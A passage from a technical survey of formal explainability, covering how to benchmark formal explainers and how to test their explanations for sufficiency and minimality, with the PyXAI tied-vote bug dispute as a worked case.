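Wu and colleagues used the same kind of control when they reran an older version of QuickXplain. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, it returned 461 pixels with the features in their original order and 252 with the VeriX+ order. The second result matched that of VeriX+ in size but took 761 queries instead of 511.

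A second run should let each tool use its own order, since choosing a good order is part of what a complete explainer does. The time spent computing the order should count towards the total.

**Hardware** should be the same for all tools, or at least cost the same, as in VNN-COMP. Even then, a GPU would speed up FAME's bound computation but not Marabou, so papers should also report the number and type of queries.

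**Size at fixed times** shows how quickly each tool makes progress. The FAME experiment gives some of these sizes for the convolutional MNIST network. FAME had 190 features left after 0.5 seconds and 122 after 5.6 seconds, and the combined method had 114 after 34 seconds. VeriX+ finished with 160 after 57 seconds, but its intermediate sizes are missing. A tool that has not yet freed any features should count as having all of them fixed.

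At each time point, the report should also separate features that a counterexample shows to be necessary from those that are undecided. This matters most on larger networks. De Palma and colleagues explained ten MNIST images with a convolutional network of about 25,000 units, allowing 60 seconds per query. The explanations averaged 248 pixels and took 45 minutes each, but the verifier found no counterexample for any fixed pixel, so all of them could have been unnecessary.

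They therefore propose another kind of explanation, in which the explainer lets undecided pixels vary while it tests the others, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The explanations grew slightly, to 255 pixels, but 160 of those now had a counterexample, and the average time fell to ten minutes. But because the counterexamples may also change undecided pixels, they don't prove that a pixel is necessary when the undecided ones stay fixed.

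**A lower bound on the size of the minimum explanation** would show how much smaller an explanation could be. Counting the features that an attack shows to be necessary doesn't give this bound, because those features are necessary only once others have been freed. In the four-input example, b, c and d are all necessary once a is free, but the minimum explanation has one feature.

Counterexamples can provide a valid lower bound on explanation size, because every explanation must fix at least one of the features that each counterexample changes. If no two of 40 counterexamples change the same feature, every explanation needs at least 40 features. But if each counterexample has to change at least 20 of an image's 784 pixels, this bound cannot exceed 39 and may be far below the true minimum.

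The search for minimum explanations described in the first section can give a better bound. Even if the search never finishes, no explanation can be smaller than its latest proposal. If the proposals have reached 90 features when time runs out and an explainer has returned a set of 120, that set is at most a third larger than the minimum.

None of the four comparisons includes such a bound:

| Comparison | Same oracle | Same order | Size over time | Lower bound on the minimum |
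|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAME and VeriX+ | no | no | a few points, for FAME only | no |
| VeriX+ and older QuickXplain | apparently | yes, in one run | no | no |
| FaVeX and earlier searches | yes | yes | no | no |
| Merging units and plain deletion | yes | yes | yes | no |

The three comparisons with matching orders test search methods or smaller networks, not different oracles. To compare abstract interpretation with logic directly, one could run the VeriX+ search twice on the same inputs and in the same order, once with CROWN answering the queries and once with Marabou. The difference in explanation size would show how many features the looser bounds fail to free, and the difference in time would show how much longer the exact answers take.

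## Checking that explainers give correct explanations

The guarantee of a formal explanation rests on a proof about an algorithm. Deletion returns a sufficient set if the oracle is sound, and a minimal one if the oracle also settles every query. But the program that implements the algorithm has to copy the trained model into its own format, translate the model into constraints or bounds, call a solver, and turn the answer back into features. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a wrong explanation even though the proof is correct.

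Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, argues that the guarantees matter only if someone can check the implemented explainers for bugs. One approach is to certify the program itself, and he cites a 2023 paper that did this for monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when a feature rises. These are an easy case because you can check whether a set of fixed features is sufficient by running the classifier twice, once with all the other features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. Tree ensembles and neural networks generally have no such shortcut, so it is more practical to check explanations after the explainer returns them.

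### Two claims to test

A test can check two claims about a returned set S: that it is sufficient, and that no feature in it can be dropped. For an input v with class c, the queries are:

sufficiency: is there an x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S and a class other than c?
minimality, for each j in S: is there an x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S except j and a class other than c?

The first query should return no, and every query of the second kind should return yes. Checking a set of k features takes k + 1 queries.

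Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, gives an example with four yes-or-no inputs. If x₁ = 1, the class equals x₃. If x₁ = 0, the class is 1 when x₂ or x₄ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input (0, 0, 1, 1) has class 1. Testing the set {x₁, x₂, x₄} gives:

| Query | Features fixed | Input with class 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | x₁, x₂, x₄ | none | sufficient |
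| Drop x₁ | x₂, x₄ | (1, 0, 0, 1) | x₁ is needed |
| Drop x₂ | x₁, x₄ | none | x₂ is redundant |
| Drop x₄ | x₁, x₂ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | x₄ is needed |

The set is a valid explanation but not a minimal one, since {x₁, x₄} is enough. If the explainer had returned {x₁, x₂}, the explanation would have been wrong, and the last row contains the counterexample.

When a check finds that a set of features is insufficient, it produces a counterexample that anyone can run on the original model. But a finding that a feature is redundant relies on an "unsat" answer, so it is only as reliable as the solver.

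### The same test on heuristic explainers

Researchers first applied these queries to heuristic explainers. One of these, Anchor, returns a rule such that the model makes the same prediction on nearly all the sampled inputs that satisfy the rule. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) checks Anchor's rules with the sufficiency query and classifies them as incorrect, redundant or correct. The query is much stricter than Anchor's own standard. A rule that holds for 99% of the inputs it covers still fails, so a failure does not indicate a bug in Anchor.

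In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and Anchor on decision lists, boosted trees and binarised neural networks. All three explainers rarely gave correct explanations when any combination of feature values counted as a possible input. LIME and SHAP give each feature a weight instead of returning a set of features, so whoever tests them has to choose which features count as the explanation.

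Adding background knowledge, meaning rules about which feature values occur together, changed the results. For example, if the only counterexample to an explanation is a person listed as both "husband" and "female", a rule excluding that combination makes the explanation correct. Most of the correct explanations were still not minimal, since the formal method could remove features from them.

Background knowledge can also change whether a formal explanation is minimal. If it excludes every counterexample that made a feature necessary, the feature becomes redundant. However, the rules that make up this knowledge come from data, so a new input may break them.

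### The PyXAI study

In November 2025, *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, by Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, applied such tests to PyXAI, a formal explainer for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. PyXAI is a public library from the University of Artois and the French research agency CNRS. Its developers, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, say in *PyXAI* that its explanations are guaranteed to be faithful because it generates them from the model itself.

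The study covered random forests and boosted trees. For abductive explanations, it reported how many were insufficient and how many were sufficient but not minimal. It also tested contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can be varied to change the prediction while all other features stay fixed.

The PyXAI team responded in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. It accepted that some explanations of random forests were insufficient because the program mishandled tied votes, and it fixed the bug. It said these cases were fairly infrequent in the study's results. The study had found many more explanations that were sufficient but not minimal, and the team attributed most of those to a difference in definitions.

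Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Developers of XReason and RFxpl, which explain the same types of model as PyXAI, co-wrote the study.

### How a tied vote produces a wrong explanation

PyXAI's *Random Forest Explanations* states that a forest predicts class 1 only if more than half of its trees vote for class 1. A tie therefore gives class 0. For example, a forest might have four trees and three yes-or-no features, a, b and c. Trees 1 and 2 vote for class 1 when a = 1, tree 3 when b = 1, and tree 4 when c = 1. The input (1, 1, 1) gets all four votes, so its class is 1.

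The team's reply doesn't show the faulty code, but a later talk shows how such a fault can arise. To explain a prediction of class 1, *PyXAI* (Audemard, Marquis and colleagues, 2026) has a solver search for an input on which more than half of the trees vote for class 0. This is correct for the three-tree forest in the talk's example, because an odd number of trees can't tie. With four trees, the solver would miss every counterexample on which the trees tie two to two.

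The next table runs the deletion algorithm twice in the order a, b, c, once with ties counted as class 0 and once with ties overlooked:

| Feature to free | Correct oracle | Oracle that overlooks ties |
|---|---|---|
| a | b and c fixed: a tie is possible, so a stays | b and c fixed: no majority for class 0, so a is freed |
| b | a and c fixed: at least three votes for class 1, so b is freed | only c fixed: three trees can vote for class 0, so b stays |
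| c | only a fixed: a tie is possible, so c stays | only b fixed: three trees can vote for class 0, so c stays |
| Result | {a, c} | {b, c} |

The set {b, c} is wrong because if b and c stay at 1 and a changes to 0, the vote is tied and the class is 0. Both sets have two features, so comparing explanation sizes would not reveal the error.

With this encoding, the fault affects only predictions of class 1 by forests with an even number of trees, so testing only odd-sized forests would never expose it. The PyXAI team expects ties to matter less in larger forests, which is plausible because 100 trees can split their votes in many ways, only one of which is a tie. But the deletion algorithm keeps freeing features until the vote can't get any closer, so it may reach a tie more often than ordinary inputs do.

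### Features or conditions

The disagreement over minimality arises because explanations in the study fix features at their exact values, while PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions that appear in the trees, such as "A > 5".

In the team's example, A is a number, B is yes or no (1 or 0), and the forest predicts "positive" when

(A > 5 and A ≤ 30) or (A > 5 and B = 0)

For the input A = 25, B = 0, the only minimal set of features is {A}, since A = 25 guarantees the prediction by itself. PyXAI instead gives two minimal explanations, "A > 5 and A ≤ 30" and "A > 5 and B = 0". The second includes B, which the study's test would mark as redundant. But that explanation needs both conditions. Without "A > 5", the input A = 3, B = 0 is a counterexample, and without "B = 0", the input A = 40, B = 1 is one. The explanation also covers inputs that A = 25 doesn't, such as A = 40, B = 0.

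A test based on features can be too lenient as well as too strict. Suppose a faulty explainer returned only "A > 5". The test would check only whether A = 25 is sufficient, find that it is, and pass the explanation, although A = 40, B = 1 satisfies the condition and has the other class. To test an explanation made of conditions, the solver needs to search all the inputs that meet the conditions for one with a different class, then drop the conditions one at a time to check whether each is needed.

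An explanation that fails the study's sufficiency query is still wrong under both definitions. The input being explained always meets the conditions in its own explanation, so if those conditions guarantee the prediction, fixing the features they mention at the input's exact values guarantees it too.

The team's other objection concerns what it calls the domain theory, which gives the solver the relations between conditions, for example that A > 30 implies A > 5. The team says that the study's examples of wrong contrastive explanations arise only when this theory is switched off. In the same forest, with the input A = 40, B = 0, a solver without the theory can make "A > 5" false while "A > 30" stays true. It then reports that changing "A > 5" alone would change the prediction, but that change is impossible because any number above 30 is also above 5.

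Leaving out the theory does less harm to abductive explanations. The solver then considers impossible inputs as well as possible ones, so any conditions it proves sufficient for all of them are also sufficient for the possible ones alone, though it may keep conditions that aren't needed. Neither the missing theory nor the different definition can therefore make an abductive explanation insufficient, so the cause must be a bug such as the tie-breaking fault.

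The reply is convincing about the examples it gives, but it doesn't report how many of the study's findings no longer hold under PyXAI's definition. Counting them would require rerunning the study with queries about conditions and with the domain theory switched on.

### Unsound and incomplete oracles

The tie-breaking fault made PyXAI's oracle unsound. How much damage an unsound oracle does to an explanation depends on whether it repeats its mistake.

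Suppose an oracle gives one false proof and answers every other query correctly. The false proof makes the explainer free a feature it should have kept, which allows a counterexample. Later queries only free more features, so the counterexample remains, the oracle reports it each time, and the explainer keeps every remaining feature. If the false proof comes at the tenth of 784 pixels, the explanation contains at least 774 pixels and is still wrong. If the oracle has a systematic fault, the explainer can continue to free features and return a set that is both small and wrong. In the four-tree forest, an explainer using the oracle that overlooks ties returns just {a} if it tries the features in the order c, b, a.

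A second verifier can catch both kinds of error by running one sufficiency query on the finished explanation. It should read the original model file rather than the explainer's translation, or it may repeat the same mistake. It must also be sound, and SoundnessBench shows that this can't be assumed of neural network verifiers.

An incomplete oracle causes a milder problem, and PyXAI offers one on purpose. Its "majoritary reasons" guarantee that more than half of the trees each vote for the predicted class, but the method looks at every tree separately. Audemard and colleagues illustrate this with three trees and four yes-or-no features, all equal to 1 in the input. Fixing x₁ and x₄ is enough for class 1:

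| x₂ | x₃ | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Trees 1 and 3 can each vote for class 0, but never on the same input. A method that analyzes each tree separately doesn't account for this. It counts only tree 2 as certain, so it also fixes x₃ and returns {x₁, x₃, x₄}. This set is sufficient but not minimal, but the method runs in polynomial time, and its result can be used as a starting point for finding a minimal explanation.

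The minimality query would mark x₃ as redundant, but that isn't a bug, because the developers say that majoritary reasons may contain irrelevant features. A test should check minimality only for explanations that the developers claim are minimal.

### What a shared definition and test set would settle

An explainer needs repeated checks because the libraries that train the models also change. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, version 1.1.1 dealt with the study's findings, and version 2.0.0 fixed a separate source of wrong predictions and explanations. This problem involved the base score, a constant that XGBoost adds to the sum of the trees' values. XGBoost versions after 1.7.3 store it differently, and PyXAI did not read it correctly.

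If the base score contributes 0.85 and the trees add up to −0.5, the model's total is 0.35 and it predicts the positive class. An explainer that leaves out the base score gets −0.5 and explains the negative class. Comparing the explainer's predictions with the original model's on a few hundred inputs would probably catch this kind of error before anyone runs a solver.

A common test set could settle most of the disputes over PyXAI, though each needs something different:

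| Finding | Is it an error? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient set after a tied vote | yes, under both definitions | even-sized forests and a stated rule for ties |
| Unneeded feature, such as B in the example | only if explanations consist of features | an agreed definition, or a separate test for each |
| Impossible contrastive explanation | yes, but it may come from the settings | published settings, with the domain theory switched on |
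| Explanation of the wrong class | yes, under both definitions | recorded library versions and a comparison of predictions |

Such a set should include small forests like the four-tree one, whose minimal explanations can be listed by hand. A tool's developers could then check a reported error without trusting a rival's solver.

An agreed definition would not show which kind of explanation is more useful. The PyXAI team imagines a model that decides whether a patient can receive a medication, where A is the patient's age and B is whether the patient has had a certain vaccine. If a doctor is told only that the decision follows from the patient being 25, the doctor may see nothing wrong with the decision. The condition "A > 5" shows that the model would also approve the medication for some children, which the doctor may know is unsafe.
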